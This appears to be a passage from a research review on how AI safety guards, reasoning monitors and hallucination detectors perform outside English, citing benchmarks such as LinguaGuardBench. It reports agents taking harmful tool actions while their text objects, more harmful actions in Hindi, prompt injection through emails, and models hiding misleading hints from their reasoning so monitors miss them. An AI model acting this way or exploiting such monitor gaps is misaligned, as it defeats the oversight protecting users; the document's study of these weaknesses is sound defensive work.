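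## Guards that judge an agent's actions and reasoning

An AI agent can do harm through its tool calls even when its text is harmless. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models ordinary office tools and unethical workplace requests, such as hiding female applicants from a hiring system. The models made 16,822 tool calls with real content, and in 8.6% of them a harmful call came with a refusal or an objection in the text. A guard that screened only the text could mistake such a case for a refusal. The share is uncertain because, in a small human check, the automatic judge was right in only two-thirds of the cases it labelled this way.

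Agents also take more harmful actions outside English. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 1.2% of the requests in English and 40.2% in Hindi, although its instructions were to refuse unethical ones. In the web-page experiment by Nawal and colleagues, models acted on more harmful requests in other languages than in English. A guard that checks actions therefore has more harmful actions to catch in those languages.

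### What an agent guard reads

At each step, an agent writes a thought, proposes a tool call and receives the result. Before the call runs, the guard reads the user's request, the proposed action, and all earlier thoughts, calls and results. Developers treat the request as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, because a web page or an email can contain instructions that an attacker planted.

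An agent might read an email and then propose a bank transfer. The transfer is fine if the user asked for it, and probably an attack if the instruction came only from the email. Translating the user's request correctly into Swahili doesn't change what the user wants, so if the history and the action stay the same, the guard's verdict should too.

### Changing only the user's request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to translate the 58 user instructions behind these steps into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left every thought, tool call, result and label unchanged. They then ran the guards on the original and translated versions and measured the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that changed.

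Some verdicts change for no good reason. To measure this noise, the researchers used a placebo that changed only the spacing in the English instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo, so its raw flip rate in another language would mean little. The study therefore subtracts the noise:

placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate under translation − flip rate under the placebo

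ShieldAgent, for example, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo, so its adjusted rate is 10.5 points.

The adjusted rate was higher in lower-resource languages. The table gives averages, in percentage points, for the guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, except the smallest, Gemma 4 E2B, which blocked almost nothing. The four purpose-built guards, which their developers trained to judge agents, are TS-Guard, ShieldAgent, Safiron and AgentDoG.

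| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four purpose-built guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The purpose-built guards changed their verdicts most, perhaps because their documented training data and prompts are in English. Amharic is the only language in the study that doesn't use the Latin alphabet, so the results can't separate the effect of its script from that of scarce data.

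Six English rewordings, including one with typos, a terse one and a polite, wordy one, test the effect of wording alone. Averaged over these, ShieldAgent's adjusted flip rate was 3.5 points, compared with 7.7 under translation, and TS-Guard's was 1.4, compared with 3.4. In particular guards, however, wording can shift errors as much as language does. The wordy version lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false-positive rate by 4.8 points, about as large a change as the biggest increase translation caused in any guard.

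### More false alarms or more missed attacks

A flip can correct an error as well as cause one. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and 4 to 8 points fewer in every other language, with no significant loss of recall. Flips can also cancel out. Switching to Swahili flipped 8.6% of TS-Guard's verdicts but lowered its recall by only 0.6 points. Error rates are therefore more useful to a developer than the flip rate. The table shows them for some of the guards, with changes from English in percentage points.

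| Guard | English recall | Change in Swahili / Amharic | English false positives | Change in Swahili / Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0 / 0 | 1.2% | 0 / 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | +0.3 / +1.7 | 33.8% | −0.8 / +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 0 / 0 | 35.0% | −0.6 / +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0 / 0 | 30.3% | +0.8 / +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −3.7 / −7.4 | 17.2% | −1.0 / −1.4 |
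| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4% | −3.1 / +1.4 | 26.2% | +0.6 / +2.5 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | −0.6 / +0.3 | 7.1% | −2.2 / +1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 98.9% | +0.3 / +0.6 | 37.1% | −0.1 / +0.9 |

Several open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless steps, by up to 5.0 points. Every significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this difference by size a tendency rather than a rule, because TS-Guard is small but blocked more harmless steps in German, Turkish and Amharic. Recall also fell in high-resource languages, and Nemotron Nano 9B lost more in French (4.5 points) than in Swahili.

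A guard's recall in English may matter more than its size. The four guards with significant losses caught between 41% and 86% of attacks in English. Qwen 3.5 4B and AgentDoG are smaller than most of these, but they caught 99% and 100% in English and lost no recall in translation. A guard that blocks nearly every attack, along with a third or more of harmless steps, probably gives most attacks scores well above its threshold. Its scores can then drop somewhat without reducing recall, and a rise can only add false alarms.

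The error rates also give a rough idea of whether a new threshold would help. Under the two-normal model, Nemotron Nano 9B's figures imply an AUROC of about 0.77 in English and 0.74 in Amharic. Adjusting its Amharic threshold to match the English false-positive rate would bring recall to about 49%, recovering only about 2 of the 7.4 points of recall lost in Amharic. The change in Nemotron 3.5 30B looks more like an upward shift in scores, because its recall and false-positive rate both rose in Amharic.

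Developers have little room to adjust these thresholds. The combined score that most of the guards use can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the choice is between blocking at 0.5 or above and blocking only at 1. The stricter rule didn't make verdicts consistently more stable. Averaged over the languages tested, it raised the adjusted flip rate of Nemotron 3.5 30B from 2.2 to 5.7 points and lowered that of Nemotron Nano 9B from 1.8 to 0.7.

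These changes are all small compared with those in guard models for text, such as Llama Guard 3 8B's loss of recall on Burmese answers. This is expected, because most of what an agent guard reads in LinguaGuardBench stays in English. The changes are also small compared with the errors many of these agent guards already make in English.

### Frontier guards and the missing request

The three frontier guards' error rates hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had no significant change in either rate, and GLM 5.2's only significant change was a 1.1-point drop in false positives in French. But the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 cover only German, French and Turkish, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash has results in Swahili and Amharic.

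Gemini's results provide little evidence of how well it understands Swahili requests. When the researchers removed the user's request from the input as a control, Gemini's verdict stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons, so its recall remained 97.7% and its false-positive rate 1.2%. On this benchmark, a strong guard can apparently classify a step as safe or unsafe from the history and the proposed action alone.

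That makes such a guard hard to mislead through the language of the request, but some decisions depend on the request. In the bank transfer example, if the history doesn't show what the user asked for, a guard that ignores the request can't distinguish a payment the user wanted from one an attacker planted. LinguaGuardBench provides no evidence on whether a frontier guard would handle such a case as well in Amharic as in English.

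### Why the verdicts change

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that guards react to a language mismatch between the request and the agent's thoughts, which often restate the request in English even after it has been translated into Turkish or Swahili. In about 60% of the steps, the history or the current thought contained at least 60% of the request's main words. TS-Guard's adjusted flip rate was 4.1 points on these steps and 2.4 on the others. Safiron, Claude Sonnet 5 and the two 9-billion-parameter models also had higher adjusted flip rates on these steps.

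Other guards, by contrast, changed more on steps that did not restate the request. AgentDoG's rate was 7.2 points on those steps and 2.4 on steps that did restate it, and Nemotron 3.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 26B showed the same pattern. The researchers propose that these guards treat a foreign-language request as suspicious in itself when nothing in the history explains it.

Both explanations came after the results. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that flips would concentrate on steps that didn't restate the request. Claude Sonnet 5 and TS-Guard also changed more on the restated steps when the new wording was in English, so that both versions were in the same language. A mismatch in wording might explain this, but so might something else about those steps, which tend to come later in a task. Translating the agent's thoughts along with the request would test the mismatch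 explanation directly, because it would remove the mismatch but keep the foreign language.

Another weakness is that the 1,220 steps share only 58 instructions, and a few of these account for many of the changed verdicts. For the 26 steps with an instruction to find the highest-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% in English and 92% in Turkish. This accounts for nearly a fifth of all the verdicts that TS-Guard changed in Turkish. The researchers acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 589 task runs as independent when many share an instruction. Some of the smaller significant changes might disappear in a test with more instructions.

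Demirkiran and Ernstberger work for Kontext, a security company that could benefit from evidence that existing guards are unreliable. However, they specified the main hypothesis and the first three languages in advance, and they released the translations and all 489,000 verdicts for others to check.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read this text for signs of bad intent, such as a plan to trick the user into granting access to a computer. Whether this works for a Swahili speaker depends on which language the model reasons in, how well the monitor reads that language, and whether the reasoning reveals what drives the model's behaviour.

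#### The language of written reasoning

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a language model to score written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. Reasoning entirely in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, and a mixture of languages gets 1 or 2. In one example, a model answers an English geometry question with complete reasoning in German, which gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

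Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they assume the first person to check the reasoning is the user who wrote the prompt. They also think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. They concede that the rule may not suit translation tasks or models that reason mainly in one language.

The legibility rule suits low-resource languages badly because many models reason in English regardless of the question's language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked models to think in the language of the question. Qwen3-14B wrote only 2% of its reasoning in Swahili for Swahili questions and 7% in Yoruba for Yoruba questions. Nearly all of this reasoning would score close to 0 under the rule, even though a safety team that reads English would find it easier to check than reasoning in Swahili.

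Zhao and colleagues forced the models to reason in the right language by writing the first sentence of the reasoning for them. Qwen3-14B then wrote 96% of its reasoning in Swahili, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 48% to 24%. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Llama-70B in Swahili fell only from 63% to 62%.

The loss of accuracy is larger on difficult problems. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave models competition mathematics in nine languages other than English. For models with 32 billion parameters, reasoning in the language of the question instead of English reduced accuracy by 28.8% on average, and accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every model size. This gives developers a strong reason to let models reason in English, which also suits a monitor calibrated in English.

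English reasoning can mislead a monitor too. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models sometimes make errors when they translate a question into English, so the monitor may be reading about a slightly different request. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) found that English explanations of decisions about non-English text tended to cite passages that looked like good justifications but didn't drive the decision.

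Models may not always reason in English by default. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the developers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 reward models during training for keeping to one language. If this leads models to reason in the user's language, monitors will have to read reasoning in languages such as Swahili or Yoruba, as well as English.

#### Whether the reasoning drives the answer

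A model's reasoning is of little use to a monitor if it has no effect on what the model does. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect by replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite and checking whether the probability of the model's original answer fell. They used four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the change lowered the probability by more than about 1% for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues think that models more often recall the answer directly in English and fall back on their written reasoning in Yoruba.

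They suggest that monitoring may therefore be most informative in low-resource languages, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. Models gave usable reasoning and answers for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba results may come from an unusual subset of questions. On questions that mainly test reasoning, such as mathematics and logic, models didn't rely more on their reasoning overall in lower-resource languages. Planning a complicated attack is probably more like answering those questions than recalling a fact.

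Other tests also show stronger reliance outside English, but not in every model. Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-32B gave the wrong number as its answer 12% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili, while Qwen3-32B did so 2% of the time in English and 4% in Swahili. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a study of unsolvable mathematics problems, found that Gemma and Qwen models were more faithful to their internal beliefs in underrepresented languages than in English, but Llama-3.1-8B was most faithful in English.

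A model's reasoning can also affect its answer without revealing what else influenced it. Resck and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Onyame and colleagues, in which models given misleading hints in several languages almost never mentioned the hints in their reasoning. A monitor that searched the reasoning for a hint would almost always have missed it, even if the monitor worked well in that language.

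#### The missing test

None of these experiments measures how often a monitor catches harmful reasoning or flags harmless reasoning in a low-resource language, and no other published test appears to either. LinguaGuardBench comes closest, because its guards read the agent's English thoughts next to a request in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged those steps equally well whatever the language of the request, which suggests that a strong monitor can use English reasoning about a Swahili task. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept all the thoughts in English, so their results don't show how well a monitor would judge an agent that reasoned in Swahili.

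## Confidence scores and hallucination detectors

A model can also do harm by answering an innocent question wrongly, for example by giving a nurse the wrong dose of a drug. Confidence scores estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Hallucination detectors use these scores to find fluent but false answers, so a system can withhold them or send them to a person. On simple factual questions in Bengali and Urdu, a detector can separate right from wrong answers almost as well as in English, but only if its training data include answers in those languages. A detector trained only on English answers often does little better than guessing there.

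For these monitors, AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones.

### Ways to estimate whether an answer is right

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the probability that the model assigns to its own words. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen option. For a longer answer, developers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. These probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. A model that has learned the capital of a country but not how to spell it in Urdu will get a low confidence score when it answers in Urdu.

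Developers can also ask the model how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. In a variant called P(True), the model judges whether its answer is true, and the score is the probability it gives to "true". Stated confidence is often too high. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence, but that reasoning at length before answering made its stated confidence much more informative.

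Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Developers can also train a probe, similar to the harmfulness probes described earlier, on activations from answers labeled right or wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists another family of methods, which train a separate model to predict whether another model's answer is correct.

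| Method | What it uses | Labelled answers in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from one answer | Not needed |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | Not needed |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to one question | Not needed, but the method must recognise answers that mean the same |
| Probe | Activations | Needed, unless a probe from another language transfers |
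| Separate model | Text of the question and answer | Needed, unless training in another language transfers |

The table lists only what each method needs to produce a score. With any method, checking whether the score works in Urdu requires labelled Urdu answers.

Combining methods can also help. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average by combining stated confidence with agreement between just two samples. The gain was largest in mathematics, so it may also vary by language.

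#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures agreement in meaning rather than in wording. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, computed it as follows:

1. Sample 20 answers to the question at a high temperature, a setting that makes the answers vary.
2. Compute the probability of each answer from its token probabilities.
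3. Convert each answer into a vector with LaBSE, a sentence encoder that covers many languages, and group answers whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.75.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group *C* to get *P*(*C*), scaled so that the groups sum to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ *P*(*C*) × log₂ *P*(*C*)

In one test question, the model has to name the capital of Irion County, which is Mertzon. Suppose "Mertzon" and rewordings of it have a total probability of 0.8 and two other towns have 0.1 each. The entropy is then 0.92 bits. If five towns had a probability of 0.2 each, the entropy would be 2.32 bits, and the detector would flag the answer as doubtful. If the model named the same wrong town every time, the entropy would be 0 and the detector would miss the error.

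Language matters most in the third step. For example, Bengali writers can spell "Kingstown" in more than one way. An encoder that treats two spellings as different towns raises the entropy even when the model is confident in its answer, while an encoder that can't tell two unfamiliar names apart lowers the entropy. Native speakers on the research team helped choose the cutoff of 0.75, but it was the same for every language.

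### Detectors trained in the language they monitor

Datta and colleagues tested two Mistral models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. The models answered five types of questions, about 2,500 of each, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three types tested recall of a place's capital, country or official language. The other two were multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities, which weren't available in Urdu.

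The researchers compared semantic entropy with SelfCheckGPT, which measures how similar the wording of sampled answers is, and with a probe. The probe is a small neural network that reads the model's last layer at the first token of the answer. They trained it on 80% of the answers, about 2,000 for each language and question type, and tested it on the rest.

On questions about capitals and countries, the models' accuracy was mostly 45% to 90% lower in Bengali and Urdu than in English, but the probe's AUROC was usually only 5% to 10% lower. Llama 70B, for instance, named the right capital 86% of the time in English and 31% in Urdu, while its probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

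The table shows averages over the four models for three of the five question types. The first two AUROC columns are for a version of the probe that reads the attention mechanism's outputs.

| Questions | Language | Model accuracy | AUROC, probe trained in the same language | AUROC, probe trained in English | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
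| Capitals | German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Capitals | Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Capitals | Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Countries | English | 78% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Countries | German | 51% | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Countries | Bengali | 28% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Countries | Urdu | 27% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Science | English | 61% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Science | German | 54% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
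| Science | Bengali | 42% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Comparing percentage falls makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. On Bengali questions about capitals, the same-language probe lost 30% of its advantage over that baseline, while the models lost 64% of their accuracy. On science questions, where a guess among four options is right 25% of the time, the probe lost 48% of its advantage over guessing and the models lost 53% of theirs. The detector is therefore clearly more robust than the models on factual recall, but only slightly more robust on multiple-choice questions.

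Some of that loss is unavoidable. Mistral 7B got 23% of the Bengali science questions right, which is no better than guessing, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.51. When a model guesses, no probe can predict from its activations which guesses are right.

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up because it is easier than generation. A model writing in Urdu has to select from many tokens that were rare in its training data, whereas a detector only has to classify something as "right" or "wrong". In support, they show that models' first-token predictions become much less certain in low-resource languages, while the detectors' outputs stay about as decisive as in English. But a detector can be decisive and wrong, so this evidence doesn't explain why its AUROC holds up.

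A stable AUROC also doesn't mean that users get equally reliable answers across languages. Suppose a developer sets a cutoff for each language that accepts 80% of the correct answers about capitals. Under the two-normal model, with the average figures in the table, about 12% of the accepted answers would be wrong in English and 66% in Urdu. Even if the Urdu detector matched the English AUROC of 0.80, 56% of the accepted answers would be wrong, because the model makes so many more mistakes in Urdu.

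### Detectors trained only in English

The probes that did well in Bengali and Urdu had each trained on about 2,000 labelled answers in that language. When the researchers trained them on English answers instead, the average AUROC on capitals fell from 0.71 to 0.56 in Bengali and from 0.70 to 0.52 in Urdu. In Mistral 7B, the English-trained probe scored 0.41 in Urdu, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Training on all five languages together brought AUROC back up to 0.71 in Bengali and 0.67 in Urdu.

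To explain how this can happen, Datta and colleagues imagine a single number in the model's activations. In English it averages −5 for wrong answers and 5 for right ones, and in Urdu it averages 10 for wrong answers and −10 for right ones. With a standard deviation of 1, right and wrong answers separate almost perfectly in both languages, but a probe trained on English would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the order of the scores is reversed. The probe would have to learn a new rule from Urdu examples.

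Most of the observed AUROC values are slightly above 0.5, so the English rule is usually barely better than chance in the new language, but not reversed. The rule also transfers badly to German, a high-resource language, where the AUROC on countries fell from 0.88 to 0.62, so scarce training data for the language can't be the only cause.

On the science questions, the English probe did almost as well in Bengali as the Bengali probe, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.64. One possible reason is that a probe that reads the last layer at the first token of the answer depends partly on which token the model is about to write. An answer to a multiple-choice question starts with A, B, C or D in every language, while the name of a capital starts with a different token in Bengali than in English. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

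On the factual questions, a developer without labelled answers in the target language would have done better with semantic entropy than with the English probe. For questions about countries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 in both Bengali and Urdu, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for the English probe. The English probe did better on the Bengali science questions (0.62 against 0.56), but neither method would be a strong monitor.

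### A French probe applied to other languages

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) had more success with transfer. They trained a probe on French answers and applied it unchanged to Spanish, English, Polish, Russian and Japanese, but none of these six languages is low-resource.

Their probe doesn't depend on a single layer. It learns a number *w*(ℓ) for each layer ℓ of the model and turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

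α(ℓ) = exp(*w*(ℓ)) / Σ exp(*w*(*k*)), with the sum over all layers *k*

It then averages the activations *h*(ℓ) with these weights and applies logistic regression to the result:

*h̄* = Σ α(ℓ) × *h*(ℓ)

P(correct) = σ( *v* · *h̄* + *b* )

The probe learns *w*, *v* and *b* together, so it can give more weight to layers that help predict correctness. Averaging across layers makes sense because each layer adds its output to the previous layer's, so a given position in the activation keeps roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next.

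The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on two sets of short-answer questions. One is MKQA, which consists of general questions, and the other is a selection from Global-MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, without the answer options. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B when the French probe read the last token of the answer.

| Language | MKQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Global-MMLU accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
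|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the probe ranks answers less well the more a language differs from French. On MKQA, AUROC is as high in Spanish as in French and lowest in Japanese, though a probe trained on Japanese answers reached 0.87 there. The pattern is only approximate, since AUROC on MKQA is higher in Russian than in English or Polish, and the five new languages score nearly the same on Global-MMLU. When the researchers repeated the experiment with each language as the source, probes still transferred best between related languages that share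 a script.

#### Why lower accuracy upsets probability calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't follow linguistic distance. Across all pairs of languages, the probe's probability calibration transferred best when the model was about equally accurate in both. A probe learns how often answers are right in its training language, and its probabilities are too high in a language where right answers are rarer. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same to the probe in both languages, then

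true odds = stated odds × (odds of a correct answer in the new language / odds in the training language)

As an invented example, suppose that 50% of answers are correct in the training language and 20% in the new one. The overall odds of a correct answer are then 1 in the training language and 0.25 in the new one. A stated confidence of 0.8 implies odds of 4 to 1, so the true odds in the new language are 4 × 0.25 = 1, or a 50% chance of being correct. The same adjustment lowers every confidence but keeps their ranking, so AUROC doesn't change.

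This mechanism is real, but it explains little of the worst result in the table. The model's accuracy on Global-MMLU differs by only five points between French and Russian, which by this formula would change any stated confidence by less than 7 points, yet the ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.42. Only 22% of the Russian answers were correct, so an error that large must come largely from overconfidence. The probe's scores for Russian answers were therefore probably too high for some other reason.

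#### A low calibration error can be uninformative

A monitor can also have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, half of the answers were correct and one estimator gave every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0, but its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

In Kyriakou and colleagues' comparison, P(True) had a lower ECE than the French probe on Russian MKQA questions (0.12 against 0.16), but its AUROC was 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5. The model answered only 13% of these questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence near 0 would produce about the same ECE.

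Token probabilities ranked answers well in Japanese but were poorly calibrated. Their AUROC on MKQA was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the French probe, and their ECE was 0.56. They need no training and could be the better choice for ranking answers by risk, as long as nobody treats them as the actual chance that an answer is correct.

### Why the English and French probes transferred differently

The studies differ in their languages, their training data and the way their probes read the model.

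| | Datta and colleagues | Kyriakou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training language | English | French |
| New languages | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | Spanish, English, Polish, Russian, Japanese |
| Questions in training | One type at a time, such as capitals | A mixture of topics |
| Layers | Last | Weighted average of all |
| Token | First of the answer | Last of the question or answer |
| AUROC in new languages | 0.52 to 0.62 on capitals | 0.64 to 0.82 on MKQA |

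The choice of languages explains some of the difference. Bengali and Urdu are harder cases than Spanish or Polish, and the French probe was also weak in Japanese. But the English probe did poorly even in German, so other factors matter too.

The choice of layers is a likely cause. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed middle layers from their probe, it became worse at ranking answers in new languages. Removing later layers sometimes improved its ranking, probably because those layers hold information specific to French. Datta and colleagues used only the last layer. Transfer remained poor even when they averaged over the answer's first ten tokens, so the choice of token seems less important.

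The training questions may also matter. A probe trained only on questions about capital cities could learn cues that work only for English place names, while training on a mix of topics makes such cues less useful. Neither study applied a probe that uses the middle layers to Bengali or Urdu. Doing so would show how much of the failure comes from the probe's design.

### Probability calibration outside English

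Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2022 that two early multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, were poorly calibrated, especially in low-resource languages such as Swahili. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem persists in newer models, based on tests of eight families of open models in more than 100 languages, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

LLaMA3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% across the 14 other languages in one benchmark. The gap was smaller in most other models. It was 1.6 points in Qwen3, whose training data cover 119 languages. Olmo3 was slightly better calibrated in the other languages than in English. All eight models had an AUROC 6 to 16 points lower outside English, so their confidence was also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

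The Yoruba results show why both measures are necessary. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was 8.2%, lower than in any other language except English. Its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well because both were low. The model got only 27% of the four-option questions right, and its AUROC was 0.58.

#### Confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues then looked for better confidence scores inside the models. A language model normally applies its output matrix *W* to the last layer to get a probability for each token. The researchers applied the same matrix to every layer:

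*p*(ℓ) = softmax( *W* × *h*(ℓ) )

The confidence at layer ℓ is the probability that *p*(ℓ) assigns to the model's final answer. That answer is the same for every ℓ, so the choice of layer affects confidence but not accuracy.

In English, the ECE fell steadily through to the last layer. In most other languages it was lowest in the late middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that English-focused training shapes the last layers most, which makes confidence scores less reliable in other languages.

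For each language, the best method tested, LACE, selects the layers that are better calibrated than the last one and averages their predictions. It cut LLaMA3's average ECE from 22.4% to 6.0% and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. In Aya, a model built for many languages, the ECE fell from 24.4% to 11.4% but the AUROC stayed at 0.68. A developer still needs a small set of labelled questions in each language to choose the layers.

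The gains are smaller when models write out their answers. On school mathematics problems in Bengali, one measure of confidence had an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at the best layer, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. When they used separate questions to pick layers, the average ECE fell from 38.4% to 19.3% in languages other than English but rose from 14.8% to 18.1% in English.

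#### How English training changes confidence

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether training models in high-resource languages affects their confidence in other languages. They trained three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, using data in those high-resource languages. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the data, the models became more confident but no more accurate.

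The size of the effect varied. On a benchmark in 42 languages, one of the training sets raised average ECE from 0.05 to 0.32 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.02 to 0.07 for Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning doesn't always make calibration worse, since Mistral-7B's average ECE fell slightly on another benchmark, from 0.15 to 0.13.

Label smoothing, a small change to the training, reduced the calibration error. Normally, a model is trained to give the correct next token a probability of 1. Label smoothing at a rate β lowers that target to 1 − β + β/*K*, where *K* is the number of possible tokens, and sets the target for every other token to β/*K*. This discourages extreme confidence. With β = 0.1, the average ECE was 0.04 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama, with almost no change in accuracy. The method required no data in low-resource languages, but the researchers didn't report whether it improved AUROC.

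The direction of the error also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. So a developer can't correct for a low-resource language simply by lowering every confidence score.

### Reasoning in English about questions in other languages

Letting the model reason in English may improve its confidence scores without any new training. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods of scoring confidence on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the scores improved greatly and the gap with high-resource languages closed. The researchers conclude that models largely understand the questions, and that the scores get worse mainly when models have to write in a low-resource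 language.

This fits the evidence that reasoning in Swahili or Telugu lowers accuracy. The lower accuracy may also partly explain the result, since a confidence score has more to detect when a model guesses less often. The result applies to models that write out their reasoning, whereas the models in Datta and colleagues' factual tests had to answer briefly in the language of the question.

Token probabilities worked best in smaller models, while stated confidence worked best in larger ones. Token probabilities may also be a poor choice for some other tasks. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), Khallaf and Sharoff classified sentences as simple or complex in several languages and found that scores based on output probabilities became less reliable in low-resource settings. A developer who chose a confidence method by testing a small model on English questions may therefore need a different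 method for a larger model or another language.

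## How translated tests and automatic judges distort the evidence

In most multilingual safety tests, researchers translate English prompts, collect a model's answers and ask another language model to grade them. An error at any step can look like a weakness in a monitor or hide a real one. Where machine translation works fairly well, translation errors seem too rare to explain the largest gaps between languages, but they can create or hide a difference of several percentage points. Errors by the automatic judge are harder to estimate, because many studies don't check the judge in every language they test.

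### Errors in translation

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages, including Turkish, Persian and Bengali, mostly using GPT-5-mini. Two of the sets, StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, contain harmful requests. A third, XSTest, is the source of Balani and Panda's hard negatives.

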